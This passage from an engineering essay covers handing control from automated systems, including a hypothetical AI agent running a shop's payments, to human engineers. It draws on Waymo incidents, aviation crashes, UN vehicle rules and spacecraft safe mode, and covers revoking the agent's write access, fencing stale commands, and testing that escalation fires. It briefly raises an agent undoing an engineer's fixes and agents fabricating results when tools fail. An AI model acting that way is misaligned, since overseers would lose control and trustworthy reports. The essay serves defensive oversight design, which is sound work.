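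Repeating the main points back can reveal a misunderstanding that pressing a button can't. The shop could ask the engineer to type the first action they plan to take. This takes a few seconds and would show whether they had misread the message.

It must also be clear who has control. On flight 447, the second co-pilot took over the controls at one point, and the first took them back almost immediately without saying so. The shop's monitor should show the name of the one person in control and reject changes from anyone else, including the agent, until that person hands over control.

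People can still miss a good message among bad ones. Before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, the operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, according to the UK's Health and Safety Executive. Under the industry alarm standard ISA-18.2, more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator is a flood. The shop should therefore group alerts by cause, as it does with its agents' requests for help.

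### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had to deal with hundreds of its driverless taxis facing this problem on the same afternoon. Waymo (2026) described the incident in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car first sends a request to remote assistance staff, who respond without driving the car, and waits until one of them confirms that it can go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company had introduced this check early on as a precaution, and it had worked well in smaller outages.

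The filing gives these approximate times:

- 12:00 PM: the first traffic lights fail. For several hours the cars cross dark intersections without notable problems.
- 3:00 PM: Waymo starts to call some cars back because its own buildings have lost power.
- 5:00 PM: requests rise far above the usual number and answers slow down. Some cars stand still at dark intersections while they wait.
- 5:55 PM: Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up the work of parking cars or returning them to the depot.

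Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car couldn't proceed without outside help, as the regulator defines it. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

Waymo points out that not all the stops involved dark traffic lights. The count may include stops caused by erratic drivers, the extra congestion, or routine events such as waiting behind a stationary vehicle. It also says nobody can be sure a car needed help without an expert review of each stop. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings didn't lead to a long stop.

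Even if only a small share of stops go badly, they can do a lot of harm. Staff or first responders had to move at least 63 cars by hand, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire.

The city's dispatchers had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The hotline was overloaded at the same time as the first queue. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally.

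Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed. He called it an "operational management failure" because the company couldn't help so many cars at once. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble, which on the company's timeline was almost an hour before it did. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

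In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith suggests that Waymo may also have sorted and assigned requests badly, which can make delays longer than a staff shortage alone would. Some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so agents may have needed to free particular cars first. Smith labels this as speculation, and Waymo hasn't published enough about its queue to confirm it or rule it out.

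### How long would the cars wait?

A simple calculation shows how a blackout in one city can slow down a whole fleet. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote-assistance agents were on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. These figures are already dated, since Waymo provided over 400,000 rides a week then and more than half a million by November.

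The other inputs are assumptions, because Waymo hasn't published them:

- An agent needs 30 seconds to answer a request.
- A car normally sends one request for every 30 minutes of driving.
- In the blackout, a car sends one for every 5 minutes of driving.
- All 3,000 cars are on the road, with all 829 in the blackout at once.
- Any agent can answer any car, and requests join a single queue.

Seventy agents can answer 140 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car drives for 30 minutes and then spends half a minute getting an answer, so the 3,000 cars send about 98 requests a minute (3,000/30.5). That keeps about 49 agents busy on average. If the cars' requests are independent, the number of busy agents typically varies by about 7 (the square root of 49), so 70 agents are enough on nearly every ordinary day.

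In the blackout, the 829 cars would send 151 requests a minute if they never had to wait, and the other 2,171 would send 71. The total of 222 is far above capacity, so a queue forms. While a car waits, it sends no new requests, and this eventually brings the load back down to 140. If W is the wait in minutes, then

2171/(30.5 + W) + 829/(5.5 + W) = 140

The wait works out to about five minutes for every car, because they all share one queue. A substation fire in San Francisco would make a car in Phoenix wait five minutes for an answer.

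| Change to the example | Wait in the blackout | Wait elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Only half of the 829 cars are there at once | 1.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 90 agents instead of 70 | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Agents answer cars outside the blackout first | 6.5 minutes | Almost none |
| About 111 agents | Almost none | Almost none |
| Blackout cars send a request every 12 minutes | Almost none | Almost none |

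The basic example probably exaggerates what happened. It implies more than 4,000 five-minute waits in the blackout area between 5:00 and 5:55 PM, but Waymo recorded only 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in eleven hours. The 829 cars weren't all in the area at once, and the real request rate may have been lower. The second row of the table may therefore be more accurate.

Unlike the card processor's backlog of retries, this queue stops growing by itself. But it could be worse than calculated, because a car waiting at an intersection blocks the cars behind it, and some of those will then send requests too.

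*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) works out how to staff a remote support centre when requests arrive in batches. It concludes that such a centre needs far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car would. In its model, though, a batch comes from a single car, whose request the system splits into several possible scenarios for different people to answer. A blackout creates a batch of requests from many cars, and the company can't choose the size of that batch.

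### How often do the cars need help?

The request rate is the most important unknown in the calculation. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff help their vehicles, and all seven refused to disclose it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Published substitutes for the rate at which cars request help can be badly misleading. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) estimated staffing by assuming that a car needs help once in 397 hours, the rate at which Waymo's test cars disengaged in California in 2018. It also assumed that each case takes five minutes, so one fully occupied agent could support almost 4,800 cars. Waymo has one agent on duty for every 43. Agents need spare time and have other duties, but a hundredfold difference suggests that cars now request help much more often than the test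 cars disengaged in 2018.

Markey's report focuses more on latency, the delay on the connection between the car and the agent. Average one-way latency ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. That could matter in a moving scene, because the agent sees it slightly late. But in the blackout, cars waited minutes for an agent, so a faster connection wouldn't have helped them.

### When the human gives the wrong answer

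A person can also answer promptly and be wrong. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car without passengers stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out while it picked up children. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A human agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus, which is illegal in Texas. Nobody was hurt. This account is preliminary and comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

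Markey's report raises the possibility that the agent had no US driving licence or saw an outdated picture. About half of Waymo's agents work overseas, but the NTSB says this one was in Novi, Michigan. The NTSB hasn't yet determined why the agent gave the wrong answer.

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. This car had already stopped correctly but then followed such advice, so its request for help made a safe situation unsafe.

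The out-of-the-loop problem may make such errors more likely. Waymo's agents don't watch the cars continuously, so each request shows them a scene they haven't been following. For most questions, a quick look is probably enough. Here, though, a wrong "Yes" would delay the car by perhaps a minute, while a wrong "No" could kill a child. The car could require a second agent to confirm a "No", or stay put until the bus's lights stop flashing. The shop should apply the same rule when an engineer's answer would let its agent delete data.

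### One decision for many systems

On the evening of the blackout, agents answered much the same question again and again. Waymo's cars can now receive a message that an area has lost power, so they "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at each dark light, a Waymo director told city officials (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo has also added an internal alarm for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for prioritizing problems.

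Based on this calculation, a message to the whole fleet seems to be the best of these changes. Removing the queue by hiring would take about 41 more agents on every shift, and most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. The message would only have to cut requests from one every 5 minutes to one every 12.

A group decision works when the right answer is the same for every system, as with "Treat dark lights in this area as four-way stops." It doesn't work for "The bus is not loading children," because that depends on what is in front of each car. A wrong group decision also reaches every car at once, so it makes sense to try it on a few cars first. It also makes sense to give the decision an expiry time, since power may come back street by street.

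For the shop's 200 agents, one message to stop charging cards for an hour could replace nearly 17 hours of separate five-minute answers.

Correlated faults can also have causes other than power cuts. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis froze at the same time in Wuhan, China, trapping some passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Passengers, rather than the cars, overloaded the support line. One passenger needed more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes to reach customer service, according to Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026).

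Cars with the same software can also make the same mistake without asking for help. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three of them had entered the same construction closure on one day, and in a separate incident a car had tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). After the first such mistake, a company should be able to close that road to its whole fleet.

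### Tying fleet size to human capacity

Group decisions take time to make, and some faults have no common answer. A company therefore also needs a limit on how many systems it runs for each person on duty. Let c be the number of agents, s the minutes needed to answer a request, T the normal driving time between requests, t the driving time between requests during a shared fault, and q the share of the fleet that the fault affects. There is no lasting queue as long as the fleet size N satisfies

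N × [(1 − q)/(T + s) + q/(t + s)] ≤ c/s

With the assumptions above, 70 agents can support these fleets:

| Share of the fleet affected at once | Largest fleet without a lasting queue |
|---|---|
| None | 4,270 cars |
| 10% | 2,940 cars |
| 28% (829 of 3,000) | 1,890 cars |
| All | 770 cars |

A company that sets its limit from ordinary days would allow 4,270 cars, and would be overwhelmed whenever a fault hit more than a few of them at once. Planning for the worst case would allow only 770, which may be too expensive if such faults are very rare. With 3,000 cars, the agents can cope with a shared fault that affects about 280. A company that operates in many cities can keep the share of its cars affected by a local blackout low, but it can't do the same for a bad software update that goes to every car at once.

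The limit can also change during the day. In the example, 70 agents could keep up with about 380 cars in the blackout area, so Waymo would have had to take about 450 of the 829 off the road. An automatic rule could stop more cars from being sent into an area as soon as answers there took longer than, say, a minute. It wouldn't remove the cars already there, but it would take effect well before 55 minutes had passed.

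California's regulator gained some of these powers in April 2026. Under the new rules, it can restrict a company's fleet size, location or hours, and companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. If emergency officials close an area, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The 30-second rule should prevent another 53-minute hold, but it doesn't cover a car's own request, which could still go unanswered for five minutes.

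Companies must also report when a car gets stuck in a traffic lane, and whether several got stuck together. But a stop counts only if somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it away. By that definition, more than 96% of the long stops in San Francisco would not appear in the reports. Regulators would learn more about whether a company has enough staff if they also collected the number of requests and the longest waits.

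## What should the system do until a human has control?

Stopping can leave a system in a dangerous place. During the December 2025 blackout, some Waymo cars stopped where they were with their hazard lights on and blocked intersections, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025). A system that has called a human therefore needs a plan that keeps working for as long as the wait might last.

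### Fail-safe and fail-operational

When a fault occurs, a fail-safe system goes to a safe state, usually by stopping. For example, a lift that starts to fall clamps itself to its rails. A fail-operational system keeps doing its job after a fault, at least until it can reach a safe state. Some automatic landing systems on airliners work this way. If one part fails just above the runway, the remaining parts complete the landing, because handing over to the pilots at that height would be riskier.

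Fail-operational designs cost more because they need more backup components. If a system has only two computers and they disagree, it may have to stop, but a third computer allows a majority vote.

Most systems need both fail-safe and fail-operational parts. The shop's card payments are fail-safe, since the checkout page stops charging cards in an emergency. But the page can save orders as unpaid only if the order database still works, so the database has to be fail-operational. If the database has failed, the shop needs another safe state, such as closing the checkout.

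### Ten seconds for the driver

In automated driving, the safe state is usually called the minimal risk condition. *Minimal risk condition* (2020), from the British standards body BSI, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a vehicle can't complete its trip.

UN Regulation 157 sets out how a car should get there. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record (2020). It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver doesn't have to steer but must be available to take over.

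The 2023 text of *UN Regulation No. 157* requires the car to issue a transition demand, which is a request for the driver to take over, as soon as it detects a relevant fault or an unexpected event such as roadworks. The table shows what happens when the car stays at 130 km/h, the highest speed allowed, and the driver never responds.

| Time after the request | What the car does | Distance travelled |
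|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a warning, adds a sound or vibration, and turns off any film on its own displays; keeps driving | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Makes the warning stronger, including one the driver can feel | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Turns on the hazard lights and starts to brake, normally at no more than 4 m/s² | 361 m |
| About 19 s | Comes to a standstill | 524 m |

For a planned event, such as the driver's motorway exit, the system must request a takeover early enough for the car to stop before the exit. At a steady 130 km/h, that is at least 524 metres before the exit.

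Ten seconds is a reasonable minimum wait before the car starts to stop, since even in the slowest group of drivers in the takeover studies, only about one in a hundred would need longer. Those drivers can still take over while the car brakes. But the car's sensors, steering and brakes have to keep working for about 19 seconds after the fault, so even a car that responds to faults by stopping has to be fail-operational for that long. After a severe failure, such as a loss of electrical power, the regulation lets the car start stopping immediately.

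The car must aim to stop where the risk is lowest under the circumstances. Cars approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes before stopping, for example to reach the hard shoulder. A car that can't do this stops in its own lane. The international standards body ISO (2024) similarly distinguishes stops in a traffic lane from stops on the shoulder. It sets tests for the two simplest types, a straight stop and a stop within the lane.

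UN Regulation 157 has two other rules that the shop could copy. The first is that, during a transition demand, the car must confirm that the driver is both holding the wheel and attentive before handing over control, for example by checking that they are looking at the road. Steering firmly enough to override the system also ends automatic control. These checks show that a driver is physically ready, but not that they understand the situation.

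The second rule is to check that a person is available before the system needs one. The car looks for at least two signs of an available driver, such as blinking or using the controls, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't find them, it warns the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it requests a takeover. The shop could send the engineer a test page at the start of each shift and stop the agent from installing releases until somebody answers the page.

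### The newer UN regulation

Regulation 157 is written for vehicles with a driver in the seat. A newer regulation, expected to be number 185, also covers vehicles with nobody to take over. The UN's forum for vehicle rules approved it in June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said it was expected to enter into force in about a month, but it has not done so. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and more than a fifth of the parties would have to object to block the regulation. The earliest it can take effect is therefore the end of January 2027.

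*The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the new rules distinguish systems that need a fallback user, who must take over on request, from systems that don't. If the user doesn't respond, or there isn't one, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition".

The rules leave open how the vehicle comes to a stop. Under proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle is expected to end up fully stopped with its parking brake on. It could stop in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that the drafters also proposed dropping an explanation of how the two types of system might differ, because they hadn't fully explored the question.

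This flexibility makes sense because no stopping place is right in every situation, but it makes bad stops harder to count. *ADS* (2026), by the engineering association SAE, points out that the text neither defines an unsafe stopping place nor requires a report when a vehicle stops in one. Another proposal, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would clarify that both types of system must aim to stop somewhere safe and legal. Until regulators define an unsafe stopping place, a manufacturer could report very few failures even if its cars regularly stopped in traffic.

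### Spacecraft safe mode

A spacecraft can't stop either, and help from Earth may take hours to arrive by radio. When its computer detects a fault it can't handle, it enters safe mode. It typically switches off its scientific instruments, turns its solar panels towards the Sun, keeps its equipment within a safe temperature range and sets up a simple radio link with Earth. Then it waits for instructions.

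On 4 July 2015, ten days before it flew past Pluto, NASA's New Horizons probe switched to its backup computer because its main computer was overloaded. Controllers lost contact with it for about an hour and twenty minutes. Radio signals took about four and a half hours each way, but the team had the probe ready for science again on 7 July.

Safe mode preserves what a rescue depends on, including power. A spacecraft with its solar panels facing the Sun can often collect at least as much power as it uses and wait for weeks. The Spirit rover's drained batteries showed how much a rescue depends on power.

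Safe mode would be the wrong response during some manoeuvres. A probe that stops its engine halfway through entering orbit around a planet may fly past it and never get another chance. Engineers therefore usually restrict safe mode during such manoeuvres and design the spacecraft to finish them on backup equipment. An AI agent that is moving a database to a new format may need a similar exception, because a half-converted database could be worse than either version.

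### When a safe state runs out

On the night of 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic as crowds left the fireworks at San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home* and The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) also report that cars ran out of battery. Waymo blamed extreme congestion and unplanned road closures. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that San Francisco's mayor later contacted the state about the cars' part in the gridlock.

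A stopped electric car still needs power for its computers, sensors and air conditioning. Suppose it has 12 kWh left, uses 3 kW while standing, and needs 3 kWh to reach a charger. With E as the energy left, E_r as the reserve for the trip and P as the power it uses, it can wait

(E − E_r) / P

which is three hours here. After four hours the battery is empty, and the car has become an obstacle that can't move even if the road clears.

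If a recovery crew needs 90 minutes to reach the car, the car should therefore call for help within the first 90 minutes of the three hours. Switching off the air conditioning might cut power use to 2 kW and let the car wait four and a half hours. Doing so is fine when the car is empty, but not always when it has passengers.

An event that leaves cars stranded for a long time can also delay the help they need. A tow truck has to get through the same traffic. ABC7 San Francisco reports that many people in the area lost mobile phone service, and Philip Koopman, who had criticised Waymo's response to the blackout, warned that a car without a connection can't get remote help. The report doesn't establish whether the stuck cars lost their connections. A company that bases its estimate of how long a safe state lasts on an ordinary day will overestimate how long it lasts in a crisis.

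### The procedure for a software agent

In the shop's second incident, the safe state begins at 14:22 and can last until 16:22. The procedure for the wait has seven steps:

1. **Stop new actions.** The monitor blocks the agent's new and queued commands. This has to include scheduled jobs and any other agents that it has started, or one of them may carry on with the repair.
2. **Finish or undo the action in progress.** If the agent is restarting a server, it should finish, because half a restart leaves the server off. If it is changing a setting on ten servers and has reached the fourth, it should undo the first four. If it can't do either within 30 seconds, the monitor freezes the action and records how far it got.
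3. **Give up write access.** The monitor takes away the agent's permission to change anything but lets it keep reading. Removing a permission may not cancel a login that the agent already holds, so these logins should expire within minutes, or the monitor should check every command.
4. **Save state and evidence.** The monitor makes a final copy of the evidence, including the list of repairs. The agent can't do this itself, because it has just lost its write access.
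5. **Page the engineer.** The page goes out at 14:23 even if an earlier step has failed. Otherwise, a stuck copying job could keep the shop from calling anybody.
6. **Wait for acknowledgement.** The engineer has ten minutes to accept control, and then another ten to enter a first planned action.
7. **Page the next person.** If either time limit passes, the monitor pages somebody else and keeps the safe state going.

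The second time limit in step 6 is for an engineer who presses Accept and then falls asleep again. Many paging tools stop alerting people once someone acknowledges the alert, so a careless tap could leave nobody working on the fault until the deadline.

In the incident, the engineer accepted at 14:31, two minutes before the system would have paged a colleague. Suppose each person accepts within ten minutes 80% of the time. With three people on the list, someone accepts by 14:53 in 99.2% of emergencies, which leaves about an hour and a half for the repair. If the shop wants to keep an hour for the repair, the system has time to send six pages. A company with only two engineers could page each of them three times.

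The 99.2% figure holds only if people miss pages independently. If all three pages go through the same mobile network and it fails, nobody answers. At least one person on the list should be in another city or reachable by a different route. Paging everyone at once would save time, but several people may start work at the same time, or each may assume somebody else has accepted.

### Why only one party may hold control

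The agent controls the payment service until 14:22. A simple script that can only stop card payments then has control until 14:31, when the engineer takes over. A growing problem gets no response if nobody has control, and two parties who both have control can undo each other's work.

The second problem contributed to the crash of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, which killed all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, so an automatic system pushed it down. The captain corrected this more than 20 times. Each correction stopped the system for only a few seconds, and then it could push the nose down again. Boeing later changed the software so that the system compares two sensors and acts only once each time they indicate that the nose is too high.

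An agent that keeps making repairs can interfere with the engineer's work even when the repairs themselves are harmless. Suppose the engineer lowers the connection limit at 14:40, the agent restarts a server at 14:41, and test payments start to work at 14:42. The engineer can't tell which change helped, and may leave the wrong one in place. An agent that treats the new limit as a fault may also change it back.

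Taking away write access doesn't stop a command that the agent sent earlier and the network delivers late. A numbering system can catch such commands. The monitor gives each new holder of control a higher number, say 41 for the agent, 42 for the script and 43 for the engineer. Every command carries its sender's number, and the servers reject any number lower than the highest they have received from the monitor. The agent's late command still carries 41, so the servers reject it once they have received 42 or 43.

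If the engineer's laptop loses its connection, control should return to the script, not the agent. The agent can still help by searching logs or drafting commands for the engineer to run.

Some automatic protection should stay on during a handover. When a driver switches off a system covered by Regulation 157, emergency braking must remain available, but the car may not switch directly to another function that continuously steers it or controls its speed.

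### Giving control back

When the engineer ends the emergency, the shop returns to the degraded phase, under the rules for changing phase. The agent now has to work on a system that a person has changed without it. Suppose the engineer leaves this record:

| Change | Reason | Instruction to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Turned off the checkout page's retries | They were overloading the card processor | Leave them off until an engineer turns them on |
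| Lowered the connection limit from 100 to 50 | Doubling it had made the timeouts worse | Treat 50 as the correct value |
| Blocked new releases | The processor may slow down again | Keep the block until 9:00 tomorrow |

Without the first line, the agent could find that the retries were off, conclude that this was a fault, and turn them back on.

People forget to write down changes they make in a hurry. The monitor should therefore compare the settings at 14:22 with those at the end and ask the engineer to explain each difference. It should also list data the engineer has corrected by hand, such as refunds, because the agent might otherwise issue the refunds again.

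A language-model agent should start the next repair in a new session with this record, because its old conversation is full of reasoning based on the theory that the fault was inside the payment service. The old conversation is still useful as evidence.

Before the agent gets any write access, it can spend ten minutes reading the system and proposing actions. If it proposes turning the retries on, it isn't ready. Once it is ready, the engineer can let it restart one server at a time, and later restore the rest of its degraded-phase permissions. The agent regains permission to install releases only in the normal phase.

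The rule for cars is simpler: after a stop under Regulation 157, the driver must restart the engine before using the system again. A restart is weak evidence that the fault is gone, but the car must also pass a self-check, and the driver must then turn the system on deliberately.

### If nobody ever answers

The system needs another safe state for when the first one stops being safe. If nobody has accepted control by 15:23, the monitor should start calling managers and anyone else who can reach an engineer. At 16:15, a few minutes before the stock reservations lapse, the script can close the checkout, cancel the unpaid orders and send customers a message the company approved in advance. The shop loses sales, but it can keep the checkout closed for days without charging anyone twice.

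Spacecraft engineers also plan for silence from the ground. Many spacecraft have a timer that restarts with each command from Earth. If it runs out, the spacecraft switches to another receiver in case the current one has failed. In April 1978, Voyager 2 switched to its backup receiver after controllers had sent no commands for about a week. The link had been working until then, and the backup turned out to be faulty. The main receiver then failed completely, and the mission has relied on the faulty backup ever since. The timer couldn't distinguish a broken receiver from controllers sending nothing, but the mission would have been lost without a way to change receivers.

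A long wait for a human also strengthens the case for restarting automatically. Suppose an emergency begins at 23:00 and nobody responds until 9:00. At £40 a minute, the wait costs £24,000. If a restart with the fault still present costs £20,000, trying one is worthwhile when the chance that the fault remains is below about 55%. For a 30-minute wait, that chance would have to be below about 6%. Trying a batch of 20 test payments risks much less money, since it might cost only £100 if the fault is still there.

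The owner could authorise such a test in advance, but the fixed script should run it and the agent should stay locked out. If the agent gained authority when nobody responded, a broken pager could put it back in charge of a system it had failed to repair. The owner should also limit the number of tests and require the checkout to close again if any payment times out.

None of this helps a service that routes emergency calls, which needs either a second system ready to take over or a person on duty at all times. For the shop, the last safe state has to hold until somebody is certain to be at work. If nobody is certain to be there until the office next opens, that could be 88 hours, from 5 p.m. on the Friday before a bank holiday Monday until 9 a.m. on Tuesday.

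## How do you test that escalation will fire?

The shop takes payments all day, so somebody soon notices when they stop working. The path that calls a human may run only a few times a year. If an engineer gets a new phone number, or somebody renames the team that the pager should call, that path can stay broken for months without anyone noticing until the next emergency.

Few companies seem to test whether escalation will fire. theCUBE Research surveyed 25 technology and security leaders, 19 of whom had AI agents in live use. None of the 19 let agents take high-risk actions without a person, so they already depend on someone answering. But only 4 of the 25 had tested an incident involving AI or an agent (Faye, 2026, *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan*). The sample is very small.

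### Five links in a chain

An escalation succeeds only if five things happen in turn. The figures here are invented:

| Link | What has to happen in the shop | Chance that it works | Chance that everything so far has worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The monitor registers the fault | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Decision | The rules call for a human | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Notification | The page reaches a phone | 0.97 | 0.94 |
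| Acknowledgement | An engineer accepts control | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Takeover | The engineer gets the fault under control before the safe state runs out | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The probabilities can be multiplied because each one assumes that the earlier links have worked. Although each link looks reliable on its own, the chain as a whole fails in one emergency in five.

A company that tests only the trigger measures the first two links and gets 0.97. Making those two links perfect would raise the total only to 0.83, while improving takeover from 0.90 to 0.99 would raise it to 0.89.

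These figures are also too optimistic if the company measured each link when nothing was wrong, because the fault can break a later link. AWS's outage, for example, damaged internal tools that its engineers needed. Some tests therefore have to run the whole chain while the fault is present.

### How often to test

Industrial safety engineers have the same problem with equipment such as emergency shut-off valves. A valve can rust in place while the plant runs normally, and nobody finds out until they need to close it. Engineers usually address this with proof tests, which operate the device on a schedule to reveal hidden failures. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, measures this risk by the average probability of failure on demand, the chance that the device is already broken when somebody needs it.

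Let λ be the rate of hidden failures and T the time between tests. Just after a test the device works. The chance that it has failed since then grows roughly in proportion to time and reaches about λT just before the next test, so the average is about

λT / 2

Suppose the shop's paging path develops hidden faults at a rate of 0.02 a month. With yearly tests, the average chance of failure is 0.02 × 12 / 2 = 0.12. With monthly tests, it is 0.01. The table's 0.97 for notification assumes this fault rate and a test every three months.

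The formula assumes that each test finds every hidden fault and that someone repairs it at once, but many tests are less thorough. Suppose an automatic monthly test page finds 70% of the hidden faults, and only a full yearly drill finds the rest, such as an engineer's expired login. The average becomes 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.043, more than four times the 0.01 for a complete monthly test. Most of the risk comes from faults the monthly test misses, so running that test weekly would help very little.

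The formula also assumes that emergencies are rare compared with tests. If they aren't, a real emergency will often reveal the broken pager before a test does.

### How many tests are enough?

If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1% and n at 300, this is about 5%. A company that sees no misses in 300 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. When there are no misses, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. If there is one miss, the company needs about 470 trials to support the same claim.

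Independence is the difficult part. Running one fault 300 times mostly tests one fault. Statisticians often estimate the effective number of trials as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of runs per fault and r is the correlation between runs of the same fault. If r is 0.5, thirty faults run ten times each are worth about 55 independent trials, and sixty faults run five times each are worth 100. New kinds of fault are therefore worth more than extra repeats.

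How tasks are grouped can change the conclusion. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) compared two kinds of feedback to AI agents on nine tasks from three families of incidents. Treating the nine tasks as independent gave a p-value of 0.016 for one model, which researchers would usually take as evidence of a real difference. Treating only the three families as independent gave 0.25, which is weak evidence of a difference.

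Running 300 drills with people is impractical, and twelve successful monthly drills show only that the failure rate is probably below 22%. The company should test the easy-to-test automatic links in the escalation chain hundreds of times and accept much more uncertainty about the links that depend on people.

### Checking every path through the rules

Before testing the running system, the company can check its rules for changing phase. It might check that after at most k failed repairs, the system pages a human within t seconds. For the shop, k is 3 and t is 60.

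A model checker is a program that searches every state the rules allow for a sequence of events that breaks the property. The shop has three phases, four possible counts of failed repairs, a repair that is running or not, and a page that is unsent, sent or accepted. That makes 72 combinations before adding timers, which a computer can check easily but is more than a person would check carefully.

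Suppose the property counts a repair as failed if the same alarm returns within an hour, and the recovery budget resets whenever the shop returns to the normal phase. The checker would find the loop in which each restart helps for only eleven minutes. By the property's definition, three repairs have failed, but the shop's count has never gone above one, so nobody gets paged.

The property doesn't cover repairs that never finish. If two repairs fail and the third hangs forever, the property still holds because the third hasn't failed, but nobody is coming to help. The shop also needs a property requiring every repair to end in success or failure within, say, ten minutes.

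Model checking covers rare sequences that a test team might never think of. It can't show that the software follows the rules, that the monitor counts correctly or that the engineer's phone is on.

### Injecting faults

Fault injection tests the running software by causing a fault on purpose. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication between agents, explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for.

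The classic evidence that companies neglect this testing comes from ordinary software. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 randomly selected failures that users had reported in five data systems. Of these, 48 were critical, meaning they could take down a whole cluster or corrupt data, and 92% of the critical failures came from incorrect error handling, according to the summary in *Lessons Learned From Reading Postmortems* (2015). Some of the bugs would have appeared as soon as any test ran the faulty lines, according to a passage quoted in *Value of comprehensive test coverage* (2016). Escalation code also handles errors, and it runs even less often than most error-handling code.

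A test of escalation needs faults that the agent can't repair. In Babu and Agrawal's simulator, a retry could always succeed, so it couldn't show whether an agent stops at the right time. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) labels each type of fault by whether a retry can clear it. For example, a retry can clear a short timeout but not an account suspension. In the shop, only the suspension should trigger a page.

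The testers also have to confirm that the fault took effect. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran 2,100 tests with planned faults. In 118 of them, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. The fault for incomplete data was triggered in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them, in some cases because the reply had only one row to begin with. If the fault had no effect in the same share of 300 successful tests of the shop, only about 220 would count, and the upper limit on the miss rate would rise from 1% to about 1.4%.

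The test result should come from records outside the agent. Gupta's test checks the files and issues in a working installation of GitLab, a tool for managing software projects. Kaynar and colleagues found that two language models agreed in only 67% of runs when classifying an agent's behaviour, but in 94% when comparing its final answer with the known correct one. For escalation, the pager's own log is better evidence than either kind of model judgement.

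### Testing a payment that may have gone through

A payment agent especially needs a test in which the connection fails after the charge but before the reply. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) injected crashes and lost replies into an agent's actions, such as updating a support ticket, and kept a separate record of what actually happened. When the system restarted and retried an action, the simpler designs carried it out twice in 117 of 200 cases. The full design, which gave each action a unique number and kept a durable log, never carried out an action twice.

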